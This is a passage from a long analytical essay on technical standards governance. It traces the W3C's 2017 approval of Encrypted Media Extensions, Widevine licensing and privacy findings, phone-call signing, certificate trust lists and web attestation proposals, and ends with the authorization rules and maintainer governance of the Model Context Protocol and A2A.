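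In October 2016 the group asked for six more months, and Le Hegaret (2016) announced that Berners-Lee had granted only two, citing slow progress and the continuing concerns. The members then reviewed a longer extension. Berners-Lee asked the staff to find a compromise that both sides would accept, but they couldn't. In January 2017 he overruled the objections (Le Hegaret, 2017) and promised guidelines on how companies should treat researchers who report flaws. The guidelines were voluntary, and Netflix's own programme was their starting point.

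The W3C's default rule strongly favoured EME. When members disagree about an existing group, the W3C generally lets the group continue under its charter. EME could therefore proceed without consensus, but adding the covenant required it. The rule is sensible for routine work, because otherwise a single member could stop any project by objecting when its charter came up for renewal. But EFF objected that the charter lacked a safeguard, and the rule let companies that didn't want the safeguard block it by continuing to refuse.

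Berners-Lee gave two other reasons for the failure. Most browsers already had EME, so the W3C had little to withhold from the companies that had built it. The companies in the working group were also not the ones most likely to sue. EFF had already answered the second point, arguing that partial protection was still worth having. The patent policy doesn't bind patent trolls, which never join the W3C, but it had still given many developers enough confidence to build things.

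The working group met in public, but the members' representatives debated the covenant in confidence, which the W3C considered necessary for frank discussion. The public learned that a large majority had refused the covenant, but not who they were or why.

The W3C opened its members' final review of EME on 16 March 2017. Critics, who didn't all want the same thing, included the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and Brave, a new browser company. In *Statement Objecting To EME as a W3C Recommendation* (Pitts, 2017), the Ethereum Foundation, which develops blockchain software, asked the W3C to abandon EME entirely, partly because pirates could get most films elsewhere while honest viewers lost the ability to annotate or adapt them.

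On 28 June, Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another American digital rights group, suggested a much narrower covenant that would cover only researchers who examined implementations of W3C specifications for privacy and security flaws. Hall cited about 23 objections as evidence of support for some kind of covenant, and hoped this one would leave everyone a little upset rather than some people very upset.

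Replies came within hours (Doctorow, 2017, *Re*). Doctorow called Hall's idea a meaningful compromise but wrote that EFF couldn't support it because it did nothing for accessibility or competing products. Mark Watson of Netflix replied that it resembled the Yandex version, which had drawn little interest, and that he had nothing new to say. Jeff Jaffe, the W3C's chief executive, noted that neither Netflix nor EFF supported the idea and that none of the compromises had gained much support. Doctorow objected that this one, unlike most of the others, would have materially improved EME.

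A week later EFF told the public that Netflix had dismissed the narrow covenant out of hand and that Jaffe had effectively killed it, but didn't mention its own refusal. EFF's support probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, since Netflix showed no sign of changing its position, but the refusal made it easy for Jaffe to treat the two sides as equally unwilling. It also left security researchers, who had the widest sympathy, without a proposal of their own.

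### The case for publishing EME

Berners-Lee gave his fullest defence of EME in February 2017, in the W3C's *On EME in HTML5*. He argued that the W3C had no power to forbid DRM, since it was neither a legislature nor a court. In his view, if the W3C rejected EME, browser companies would continue with it elsewhere. If browsers dropped DRM, film companies would move their viewers to apps, and if phones banned DRM in apps, they would sell set-top boxes. The W3C's *Information about W3C and Encrypted Media Extensions (EME)* (Mercier, 2016) reported that the main browsers had implemented EME by 2015.

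Berners-Lee then compared what a film company learns about a viewer who watches on a DVD, in an app or in a browser with EME. It learns nothing from a DVD. An app on a phone can record every pause, and can match the viewer's habits with their calendar if they grant access. An app on an open computer may be able to do worse, and he recalled that Sony's copy protection had installed spyware. With EME the company learns that the viewer has unlocked the film, but the browser can run the CDM in a sandbox, a confined space where it can't reach the rest of the computer. Films shown in the browser also remain part of the web, so people can link to them and discuss them on the same page.

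This argument relies heavily on the sandbox, but Berners-Lee conceded that the EME specification didn't define how well the sandbox had to protect the user. Firefox and Chrome had sandboxes because their makers chose to build them. On the Free Software Foundation's campaign site, Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards* argued that every CDM in use was proprietary, so viewers would still have to run a proprietary program. Under EME, though, that program could be smaller, and some browsers ran it in a sandbox.

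Mercier's factsheet lists other improvements made since the W3C took up the work. Viewers could switch the DRM off, delete what it had stored and reset any identifiers, and sites would have to use encrypted connections. Watson thought these changes probably wouldn't have happened without the W3C. In the W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate*, Jaffe gave the critics some of the credit, because the group had improved security, privacy and accessibility in response to their complaints. He also observed that the W3C had invented neither DRM nor the DMCA, and thought such a dispute was bound to reach the W3C once people watched films on the web.

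These arguments are in some tension, because if the W3C's refusal would have changed nothing, it is hard to see how its participation could have won so much. The W3C probably had limited leverage. Browser companies were willing to adopt privacy rules that imposed little burden on them and that their own engineers often wanted, whereas the covenant required companies to give up a legal right. This is an educated guess, because the W3C never tested what browser companies would have conceded if publication had depended on it.

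### The decision of 6 July 2017

The W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) announces Berners-Lee's decision to publish the specification and answers the objections under seven headings.

To protect users, Berners-Lee had the editors collect the limits on CDMs into one section. One limit, quoted by Streaming Media, requires browser makers to ensure that a CDM can't access information it doesn't reasonably need for playback. But he conceded that the specification couldn't technically enforce complete protection as long as CDMs were closed. Outsiders would have to check whether a CDM obeyed the rules, and the covenant would have protected the researchers best able to do that.

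Berners-Lee thought the objection about free software was answered because an open-source browser could implement the specification and Clear Key. That is true of the W3C's document, but it doesn't help the volunteer who wants to play a commercial film. He answered the objection about new companies similarly, noting that some recent browsers had managed to support a popular CDM and that the old plug-ins had been worse. The objectors had also asked for a standard interface between browsers and CDMs. The working group had tried to design one but left it out of the first version, and Berners-Lee declined to delay publication for it.

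The W3C's tests had found that EME didn't block captions, transcripts or audio descriptions. The tests did not address whether software could legally analyse a film to create aids such as epilepsy warnings. Berners-Lee agreed that DRM might leave future archives without usable copies of films, but he ruled that problem outside the W3C's scope.

He overruled the request for a covenant because only a minority of members wanted one and the group had strong support when it began its work without one. He also asked companies not to use the DMCA against security and privacy research, but the request was not binding and did little to reassure EFF.

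### The appeal and the vote

Members could appeal the Director's decision if 5% of them requested a vote within 14 days. The Register's *Web inventor Sir Tim sizes up handcuffs for his creation* put the number of members at 475, so EFF needed requests from 24. On 31 July, Mercier (2017) confirmed that EFF had enough requests. According to EFF, this was the first appeal against the Director in the W3C's history.

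EFF (2017) wanted the W3C to ask its members whether to negotiate a covenant before the W3C published EME. It argued that the W3C had never asked the whole membership this, and that Berners-Lee therefore had no proper basis for overruling the objectors. The W3C instead asked members to approve the decision to publish, reject it, or abstain. Rejection would lead to further discussions.

Voting ended in mid-September. The result in W3C (2017), the press release, was 108 for the decision, 57 against and 20 abstentions.

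| Share of | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 185 votes cast | 58.4% | 30.8% | 10.8% | – |
| The 165 votes for or against | 65.5% | 34.5% | – | – |
| All 475 members | 22.7% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 61.1% |

Berners-Lee won a clear majority even with abstentions in the total (first row), and almost two thirds of the members who took a side agreed with him (second row). But the W3C's rules at the time defined consensus as substantial support with no formal objection, and EME fell far short of that, with 57 opponents after five years of argument. The rules did allow the Director to go ahead despite dissent, and the majority is good evidence that he didn't impose EME on an unwilling membership.

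Support as a share of the whole membership is harder to interpret. Fewer than a quarter of members voted for publication, but only about an eighth voted against it, and the rest may have been indifferent, short of staff or content to let others decide. The number of members is also uncertain. The W3C gave it as 412 in March 2016 and as "more than 400" in September 2017, and with 412 members the share in favour would be 26.2%. On either figure, most members didn't vote.

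None of these numbers measures support for the covenant. A member who wanted EME with a covenant could vote to reject EME and risk losing years of work, or vote to approve it without the covenant. Votes were confidential unless members disclosed their own, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the majority came mainly from companies with a stake in DRM. Only W3C members could vote, which excluded most of the people who would use EME or build browsers around it.

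The IETF would have judged the dispute differently, because its chairs look for unanswered objections rather than majorities, as Resnick explained. Berners-Lee had replied to every category of objection, but his replies on accessibility and free software did not address much of what the objectors had said. An IETF chair might have sent the document back on those two points. The chair might still have decided against the covenant, since the members had discussed it at length.

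### What EME gained from the W3C

The W3C published EME as a standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day. In its resignation letter, EFF accused the W3C of lending DRM "its patent pool, its staff support, and its moral authority". If EFF was right, the W3C helped DRM along rather than just describing something that would have existed anyway.

The claim about patents is the weakest. EFF argued that so many overlapping patents covered DRM that companies could hardly build an interoperable system without the W3C's patent policy. But for EME, the promises under that policy covered only patents on the commands between the page and the browser, not those on the inner workings of a CDM. Browser companies had also shipped EME before it became a standard, and EFF didn't name a patent that would have stopped them, though they may have felt safer because they expected the patent promises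 to follow.

The W3C contributed its staff, who ruled on the scope, ran the task force on the covenant, drafted the guidelines on vulnerabilities and defended EME to the press. This work also produced the privacy rules that Watson praised, so it benefited viewers as well as film companies.

The industry's own statements support EFF on the question of moral authority. The W3C's press release included congratulations from the Motion Picture Association of America and from the Recording Industry Association of America, which called the result "a victory for common sense". In the same release, television standards bodies in the United States and Japan said they had built EME into their own specifications, and the Japanese group said it had adopted EME promptly as an open standard. EFF had warned in 2013 that companies had always been able to shut out particular browsers, but had never been able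 to say they were following web standards when they did.

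## Closed modules and lists of trusted parties, 2017 to 2023

Samuel Maddock spent two years building Metastream, an open-source browser that let friends in different homes watch the same video in sync. Each copy fetched the video separately and exchanged only playback information with the others. To play films from Netflix or Hulu, Metastream needed a content decryption module (CDM), the closed component that decrypts a film under EME. Maddock had built Metastream on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, and the only CDM he knew of for Chromium was Google's Widevine.

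### Asking Google for a licence

In *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me*, Maddock describes waiting four months for a short refusal from Google. He took it to mean that Google wouldn't allow DRM in an open-source project. That can't have been a general rule, because Firefox and Brave are open source and both have Widevine. According to a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished in May 2019, Google never explained the refusal, and Maddock gave up on the browser soon after.

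In *The End of Indie Web Browsers*, Maddock reviewed the alternatives. Apple offered no public licence for its CDM. Microsoft published its terms and a 22-day timetable, but charged a $10,000 advance plus 35 cents per copy sold. The W3C had suggested that someone might eventually write a CDM better suited to free software, but the film services would still have to trust it, and Maddock thought only a large corporation could persuade them. Even a developer with a Widevine licence needed Google to sign the certificates that prove a finished browser is genuine. Google therefore kept a trust list for browsers, much as the security company in the restaurant example keeps one for booking agents.

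Maddock also reported that three other small projects, ElectronPlayer, Fenêtre and Wexond, had received no answer from Google, and that even Brave had faced delays. His examples came from developers with complaints, so they don't show how often Google refused. Waterfox, another small browser, does support Widevine, which it downloads from Google's servers when a viewer needs it.

Some developers never got far enough to be refused a licence. Neowin's *Zen Browser* reported that the developer of Zen couldn't afford one and would have needed to belong to a larger company to apply. Floorp's *DRM (Video Playing Issue)*, a help page for a browser by a group of Japanese developers, once put the cost at $5,000 or more. Neither claim comes from Google. By November 2026 the Floorp developers had contacted Google about a licence, but Floorp's *DRM (Media Playback Issues)* warned users that the developers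 couldn't promise approval or estimate a date.

Browsers that had Widevine still depended on Google. According to TechCentral, Netflix stopped working in Brave in August 2017 because Google, without telling Brave, had changed how Netflix used Widevine. The repair took more than two weeks.

EFF correctly predicted in 2013 that EME would force browser developers to negotiate with other companies. Boing Boing's *How DRM has permitted Google to have an "open source" browser* (2019) blamed the W3C's standard for the refusals. The standard was only partly to blame, since Netflix would have required some kind of DRM anyway. But the old plug-ins, which Berners-Lee thought were worse for new companies, had been better for small browsers in one respect. A viewer could usually install Flash or Silverlight herself and use it in any browser that supported the common plug-in interface, even one unknown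 to Adobe and Microsoft.

### Halpin's analysis and a later test of EME's privacy

Halpin (2017), in *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM*, counted the members of the group that wrote EME. It had 273 participants, including 70 invited experts. Among the others, 53% came from browser and DRM makers, while civil society, accessibility experts and pro-DRM trade associations each supplied about 4%. Two thirds came from the United States and Europe, and none came from India or Africa. Halpin called these numbers preliminary, and he was not a neutral observer, since he had worked on security standards at the W3C and resigned from its staff during the dispute. The numbers support the complaint that few outsiders took part, but they are weak evidence of capture, because browser companies would probably dominate any group that designs browser features.

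Halpin also doubted that the sandbox would confine the CDM. Browsers at the time often ran several websites in one process with shared memory, so a flaw in a CDM inside that process could expose data from other sites. This concern seems too pessimistic for Firefox and Chrome, which ran the CDM in a separate process, but EME didn't require them to.

Halpin's argument about privacy was stronger. The EME specification warned that sites could use a CDM's identifiers to track people, and told browser makers to protect their users. But the W3C's tests didn't check whether browsers did so. Halpin thought this was possibly because such tests might have violated the DMCA. He wanted browsers to ask permission before they first used DRM, as they do before a site turns on a camera. The working group had rejected such prompts as annoying and confusing, without producing evidence that they would drive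 viewers away.

Six years later, Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2023), in *Your DRM Can Watch You Too*, ran the missing tests on Widevine. When Widevine requests a licence to play a film, it sends a Client ID, which describes the device and includes a certificate. A "privacy mode" can encrypt the ID so that websites can't read it. The researchers reverse-engineered Widevine's messages, built a web page that requested licences as a film site would, and checked whether the ID arrived encrypted. They examined nine Android browsers, seven of which supported Widevine, and six desktop browsers, five of which did.

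On Android, Firefox and two browsers marketed for their privacy, Firefox Focus and Ghostery, sent the ID unencrypted. Any site that had the viewer's permission to use DRM could read the ID, which worked as a serial number for the phone. Every Android device in the test, 317 physical and about 18,000 simulated, had a different certificate. When the researchers deleted a device's certificate and made the device fetch a new one, it received the same certificate again, even at intervals over two years. A site could therefore recognize a phone after its owner had cleared the cookies. Chrome, Edge, Opera and Samsung's browser encrypted the ID on Android, but Opera and Samsung's browser kept some stored DRM data after the user had cleared the cookies.

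Desktop browsers also leaked the ID, at least when they renewed a licence, but this did less harm because desktops with the same version of Widevine shared the same certificate. A site could learn the type of computer but not recognize an individual machine.

Mozilla paid the researchers a bounty and released a patch. But even with privacy mode on, Google and the streaming services it approves can decrypt the ID. Berners-Lee had claimed that EME would tell a film company far less about its viewers than an app would. On Android phones, at least, the company could also learn exactly which device a viewer was using.

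### Lawsuits and takedown notices

In its resignation letter, quoted in *EME is now a W3C recommendation* (2017), EFF predicted that media companies could "sue or intimidate away" people who adapted video for disabled viewers, and that EME would create browser weaknesses nobody could legally examine. In 2017, Halpin knew of no court case over browser DRM, and no security researcher is known to have been sued over EME since then.

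KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020) describes two flaws that researchers made public in Widevine's weakest protection level, which services use for low-quality video. David Buchanan announced one in January 2019 but withheld the code. In October 2020 Tomer Hadad released a browser extension that exploited the other, to show that software DRM that relies on hiding how it works will always fail. Google said it was updating Widevine to address the problem.

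Hadad soon removed the extension, citing legal reasons. In November Google sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice under section 1201 of the DMCA, and GitHub took down the copies others had made. Kühn's *A Modest Proposal In The New Age of DMCA Takedown Aggression* (2020) compared the episode to DeCSS and pointed out that the code might have led to a fully open-source player for low-quality streams. EFF's covenant would have stopped its signatories from suing over the code, but it didn't mention takedown notices. Such notices have continued, and TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* reports one from April 2025 against a project with instructions for copying OnlyFans videos. That project looks much less like security research than Hadad's extension did.

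The lack of lawsuits is hard to interpret, because researchers who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet. According to DSHR's Blog (2017), many people told the US Copyright Office that they routinely found such bugs and didn't report them. In October 2018 the Librarian of Congress widened an exemption from section 1201 for good-faith security research, according to TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, a post by a law clinic that had campaigned for the change. Patat and colleagues blame section 1201 for the scarcity of earlier research on Widevine, and say that researchers have been free to publish since 2018. Some of the protection that EFF wanted from the W3C therefore came from the US government. This protection is less secure than a covenant would have been, because the exemptions lapse unless officials renew them every three years. Section 1201 survived a constitutional challenge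 that EFF had helped to bring in 2016.

There is little evidence on whether disabled viewers and archives were harmed. EFF worried about tools that people would never build, which are hard to count. Archives may not discover for decades which films they can't open.

The W3C's defenders were right about the plug-ins. People kept watching films in their browsers after Adobe ended support for Flash in December 2020 and Microsoft ended support for Silverlight in October 2021.

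### The W3C replaces its Director

In 2017 the W3C wasn't a legal entity and had no bank account of its own. MIT and three other research institutions hosted it, and Halpin noted that it had no plan for replacing Berners-Lee as Director. In January 2023 it became a non-profit corporation whose members elect most of its board of directors. Later that year, new rules gave the W3C Council the Director's power over formal objections.

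Incorporation would have made little difference to EME. The board oversees money, staff and strategy, and it doesn't rule on technical objections.

The Council might have given better answers on accessibility and free software than Berners-Lee's weak ones, because he worked alone and its members would have had to defend their answers to one another. But the Council would not have been independent of the browser companies. Most of its seats are filled by the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, and in 2017 both included employees of Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. All three companies had built EME into their browsers. Under the rules, a Council can dismiss a member from a particular case, but is supposed to do so rarely.

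A Council also could not have made anyone sign the covenant. It could have refused to publish EME until the companies agreed on one, but the browsers already had EME, and Netflix could still have declined to sign.

Halpin's own proposal would have needed fewer signatures. He suggested that each company promise, in its existing policy on security flaws, not to prosecute researchers who examined its DRM, and that a neutral party check the wording. Only the policies of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Netflix mattered. A Council could have asked for this without a vote of several hundred members, though the companies could have refused that too.

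### Signing phone calls

The W3C never decided who should keep the list of trusted CDMs and browsers. American phone companies and regulators had to settle that question when they began to sign caller identity. Internet telephony makes it easy to display a false number, so that a call from a fraudster abroad seems to come from a neighbour or a bank. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company signs a statement about the number, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The signer gives the call one of three grades, called attestation levels:

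- **A, full:** the company knows the customer and has confirmed that the customer may use this number.
- **B, partial:** the company knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the right to the number.
- **C, gateway:** the company knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

Writing the protocol and deciding who may use it are separate jobs:

| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
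| Define the signatures and certificates (STIR) | The IETF |
| Define how phone companies use them (SHAKEN) | ATIS, a telecoms standards body, with the SIP Forum |
| Set the rules on who can sign | A Governance Authority run by ATIS, with a board from phone companies and their trade associations |
| Check each company and give it a token | iconectiv, a contractor |
| Issue a certificate to a company with a token | Approved certificate authorities |
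| Require companies to take part, and hear appeals | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) |

In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress ordered the FCC to require the system. Large companies had to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer got two more years. The FCC then cut a year off that extension for small companies without lines of their own, because they were carrying a disproportionate share of illegal robocalls.

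The FCC also keeps its own list, the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies must describe what they do to stop illegal calls. Since September 2021, other companies have had to refuse calls sent directly by a company that isn't in the database, so removal can put a small company out of business. Unlike Maddock, a phone company can read the criteria in advance and can appeal to the FCC if the Governance Authority revokes its token.

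Robocalls remained common. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, 50.5 billion in 2021, 50.3 billion in 2022 and about 55 billion in 2023, including pharmacy reminders and other calls that people want. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, but regulators were also blocking and prosecuting more callers in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the signatures.

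The results were modest partly because many signatures never arrive. Older telephone equipment can't carry them, so calls that cross it arrive unsigned. TransNexus, which sells STIR/SHAKEN software, found that fewer than half of calls still had a signature on arrival in 2023. Small rural companies have this problem even if they buy the software and follow the rules, because their calls often have to cross another company's old equipment.

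Another reason is that an A grade does not indicate the caller's intentions. A fraudster who rents a real number from a careless phone company can get an A grade, and TransNexus found robocalls that had one. The signature mainly helps investigators find the company that let the call onto the phone network. A booking agent could likewise belong to a properly identified firm and still hoard restaurant tables.

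The rules on who could sign were also too strict for small companies at first. To get a token, a company had to get its telephone numbers directly from the national administrators, but many small resellers got theirs from larger companies. These resellers had to ask a competitor to sign their calls or leave the calls unsigned. In 2021 the Governance Authority began to accept a filing in the FCC's database in place of direct access to numbers.

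### How browser makers choose certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a secure website, such as a bank's, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that confirms who controls a web address. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep their own list of trusted authorities, and no government set up these lists. An authority that all four companies reject is effectively out of business.

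Browser makers and certificate authorities write shared rules in an association called the CA/Browser Forum, but the browser makers have more power. In 2019 they proposed to limit new certificates to about a year, and the proposal failed because most of the authorities voted against it. Five months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. The other browser makers followed, and the authorities had to comply. Browser makers can also stop trusting an authority's certificates altogether. In 2017, after Symantec had repeatedly issued certificates improperly, Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in them, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

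Few people outside the industry have objected. Stricter checks and certificates that expire sooner make the web safer, and Mozilla discusses applications and removals on a public mailing list. The list also does little to exclude small websites. Since 2015 a non-profit authority, Let's Encrypt, has given free certificates to anyone who can prove control of a web address. A two-person firm can get one in minutes without asking Apple or Google, though those companies decide whether Let's Encrypt stays on the list.

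### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let any website ask for proof that a visitor's device and browser were genuine. A ticket site trying to block bots, for example, could have its page ask the browser for an attestation. The browser would pass the request to an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone. The attester would examine the device and sign a short verdict, tied to that request so that nobody could reuse it. The browser would return the verdict to the page, and the site's server would check the signature and decide what to do with the visitor.

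The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake advertising clicks, stolen accounts and cheating in games. Sites already tried to do this by collecting many small details about their visitors' devices, which also let them track people. A signed verdict would reveal less about each visitor. The proposal said it shouldn't interfere with browser extensions or shut out new browsers.

Critics didn't believe it could keep this promise. Once most visitors could supply a verdict, a site could refuse everyone else, such as people with an unusual browser or a modified phone. Any website could then treat small browsers as Netflix had, even if it had no films to protect. Mozilla opposed the proposal, and Brave and Vivaldi, which both build on Google's code, attacked it publicly. Because Google earned most of its money from advertising, many people also suspected it would eventually use the system against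 ad blockers.

The engineers had considered a safeguard called a holdback. Browsers would withhold the verdict on a random share of visits, perhaps 5% to 10%, so that sites couldn't require one without turning away many ordinary customers. But this would also have made the verdicts less useful for stopping fraud, and the engineers hadn't committed to it. Google could also have dropped the holdback later, once sites had come to rely on the verdicts.

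Google withdrew its Web Environment Integrity proposal in November 2023 after months of public criticism. It kept a narrower version for Android apps that play media inside an embedded web page. No standards body had rejected the proposal, and the W3C had pointed out in August that nobody had submitted it there.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple had already put device attestation on the web by then. It announced Private Access Tokens in June 2022 and shipped them that autumn in iPhones and Macs, mainly to spare people CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to detect bots. Tim Perry, a developer of web debugging tools, pointed this out in a July 2023 post titled *Apple already shipped attestation on the web, and we barely noticed*.

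With Apple's system, a site asks the browser for a token from an issuer the site trusts. The first issuers were Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver and protect web traffic. The device sends its request to Apple, which checks that the hardware is genuine and the user's account is in good standing, then forwards the request to the issuer. The issuer signs the token "blind", meaning that the device scrambles it beforehand and can unscramble it afterwards without invalidating the signature. The site then checks the signature. Apple can identify the device but not the site, and the issuer can't link the token it signed to the one the site receives. The site can tell only that a device that passed Apple's checks requested the token.

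This protects privacy much better than Widevine's Client ID does, and the IETF developed the underlying protocol, Privacy Pass, in public. The penalty for having no token was also mild, usually just a CAPTCHA. Perry thought market share mattered most. Safari had roughly a fifth of the browser market, so a site that turned away everyone without an Apple device would have lost too many visitors. Chrome had well over half, and a site that could get verdicts from both Google and Apple might have risked losing the remaining visitors.

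The blind signature hides the visitor's identity but does not affect who gets onto the list of trusted parties. Each issuer chooses which attesters to accept, and each site chooses which issuers to accept. A new phone maker, or a volunteer who builds their own browser on Linux, needs an attester that some issuer will trust. Cloudflare, one of the two issuers at launch, also filtered traffic for millions of websites.

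## From company protocols to the Agentic AI Foundation, 2024 to 2026

Apple's tokens can get a visitor past a CAPTCHA, but an agent also needs a way to learn what a booking service offers and to use it. In 2024 that usually meant writing custom software for each pairing of application and tool. Connecting ten AI applications to a thousand tools, such as calendars and company databases, could require 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, for a total of 1,010.

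Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. The company that owns a tool runs a program called an MCP server, and any AI application with an MCP client can connect to it. Every new server gave other applications a reason to support the protocol, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. By December 2025, MCP had 10,000 active servers, and its development kits were being downloaded 97 million times a month, according to *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, which compete with Anthropic's Claude, all supported it. Their support is better evidence of MCP's popularity than the download figure, which is probably inflated because automated systems download the same package again and again.

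Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for agents that belong to different organizations. An agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and send the first agent a task. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) imagine a restaurant manager who urgently needs ingredients. The manager's agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's inventory and A2A to get prices and delivery times from the suppliers' agents. Other protocols handle checkout and payment.

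Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its own competing protocol into it two months later. Version 1.0 of A2A followed in March 2026 with signed agent cards, which let a recipient check who issued a card but not whether the issuer is honest. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support A2A on their cloud platforms, and Huawei uses it to connect its phones' built-in assistant to the agents inside apps.

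Companies had therefore settled on both protocols well before IETF participants met in Vienna in July 2026 to argue about a charter for agent communication. By then the IETF had little leverage over those companies, a problem the W3C had also faced with EME.

### How MCP's authorization rules developed

The first version of MCP had no authorization rules. A revision in March 2025 added some, based on OAuth, but generally treated the MCP server as its own authorization server. A booking service that wanted to give agents access would have had to issue access tokens as well as check them, even if it already paid another company to handle logins.

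In June 2025 the maintainers separated the job of issuing tokens from the job of checking them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for that month classifies an MCP server as an OAuth "resource server", which checks tokens that an authorization server has issued. Clients also had to name the MCP server each token was for, to stop a malicious server from accepting a token from the diner's agent and using it elsewhere. In November the maintainers added what Model Context Protocol (2025) lists as "incremental scope consent", which lets servers ask for permissions in stages. An agent could then search for tables without also getting permission to book one.

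The newest revision dates from 28 July 2026. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the diner's agent would get its permit as follows:

1. The agent contacts the booking service's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells it where to find a file that names the authorization server.
2. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with the web address of a file that describes it. The authorization server fetches that file.
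3. The agent opens a browser window, where the diner logs in and approves the permissions.
4. The authorization server sends back a one-time code, normally along with its own name. The agent compares this name with the one it recorded earlier and stops if they differ.
5. The agent exchanges the code for a token that works only at this MCP server.
6. The agent attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is current, that it was meant for this server, and that it covers the action. If the diner hasn't approved enough, the server lists the missing permissions and the agent can go back and ask for them.

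The check in step 4 protects against a malicious MCP server that sends the agent to a fake authorization server. The fake server passes the diner on to a real one. The diner approves, the real server issues a genuine code, and the agent hands the code to the fake server. If the real server includes its name, the agent can detect the switch. An agent that connects to many unfamiliar servers is more exposed to this attack than an ordinary app that always uses the same login.

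Step 2 replaces the open registration that South criticized for producing anonymous clients. The maintainers have deprecated open registration, but clients may still use it with authorization servers that don't support the new method. The authorization server can investigate or block the web address, which costs a small developer little more than a domain name.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article on the foundation's own site, Tabata (2026) counts six authorization changes in the July release and concludes that none introduces a fundamentally new concept, because OAuth systems have used similar methods for years. Much of MCP's authorization system comes from the IETF, which published the standards for naming a token's destination, finding the authorization server and checking its name. MCP's maintainers chose which parts to use and which to require. Reusing existing standards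 makes it harder to hide an advantage for one company in the technical rules, since outside experts already know how the parts should work.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification leaves the inner workings of the authorization server to whoever runs it. The W3C treated EME's licence servers the same way. A booking service could comply fully with MCP and still issue tokens only to agents from three large companies.

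### Who decides a change to MCP

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. A2A stayed elsewhere in the Linux Foundation until it moved to the AAIF on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By 22 October the AAIF had ten projects and 305 members.

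The AAIF's governing board controls the budget and investments, recruits members and approves new projects. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement of the move, each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction. The board therefore has no vote on the text of MCP.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol decide what goes into it. Anyone can submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), which describes a change and the reasons for it, and then look for a maintainer to sponsor it. Eight Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of them are Lead Maintainers, who have final authority, can veto any decision, and appoint and remove the others. The protocol's governance document, as of early December 2026, uses the traditional open-source title "Benevolent Dictator for Life" for this role.

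Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky, who previously worked at Microsoft, co-wrote the authorization rules. He became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, when Clare Liguori of AWS joined the core group (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The eight-member group also includes Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Paul Carleton of Anthropic, so Anthropic employs at least three of its members.

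Model Context Protocol's governance rules reserve no places for companies, and maintainers keep their roles if they change jobs. But the rules don't limit how many maintainers can work for the same employer. An outsider can become a Core Maintainer after long service, but the project's table of roles reserves the top position for the founders and their successors.

Only Lead Maintainers can propose a change to these governance rules. The proposal needs a comment period of at least five days, the support of two thirds of the Core Maintainers, and the approval of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company. The Lead Maintainers can remove Core Maintainers, which weakens the vote as a check. LF Projects' approval is a stronger check because Anthropic can't replace LF Projects.

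The governance document provides no outside appeal on technical decisions. A developer who loses an argument with MCP's Lead Maintainers cannot force a vote of a wider membership, as EFF could at the W3C before it lost its fight over EME. However, MCP's maintainers must record every decision and the discussion behind it on a shared chat server, and the Lead Maintainers are supposed to explain their reasoning in public, whereas the W3C's members debated the covenant in confidence.

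When A2A moved, the AAIF wrote that competing companies' support depends on governance "that no single participant controls". MCP doesn't clearly meet that condition. Two Anthropic employees have the formal right to decide what goes into MCP, though the company itself does not, and they would find it hard to ignore their employer's interests in a serious conflict.

### Whether the board could gain power over MCP

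In February 2026 the board's new chair, David Nalley of AWS, wrote in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board's early work included setting "the governance structure for the projects under its care" (Nalley, 2026). That fits poorly with the promise of autonomy, though it may just be loose wording in a blog post. MCP's amendment rules give the board no role, and there is no public sign that the board has overruled a maintainer.

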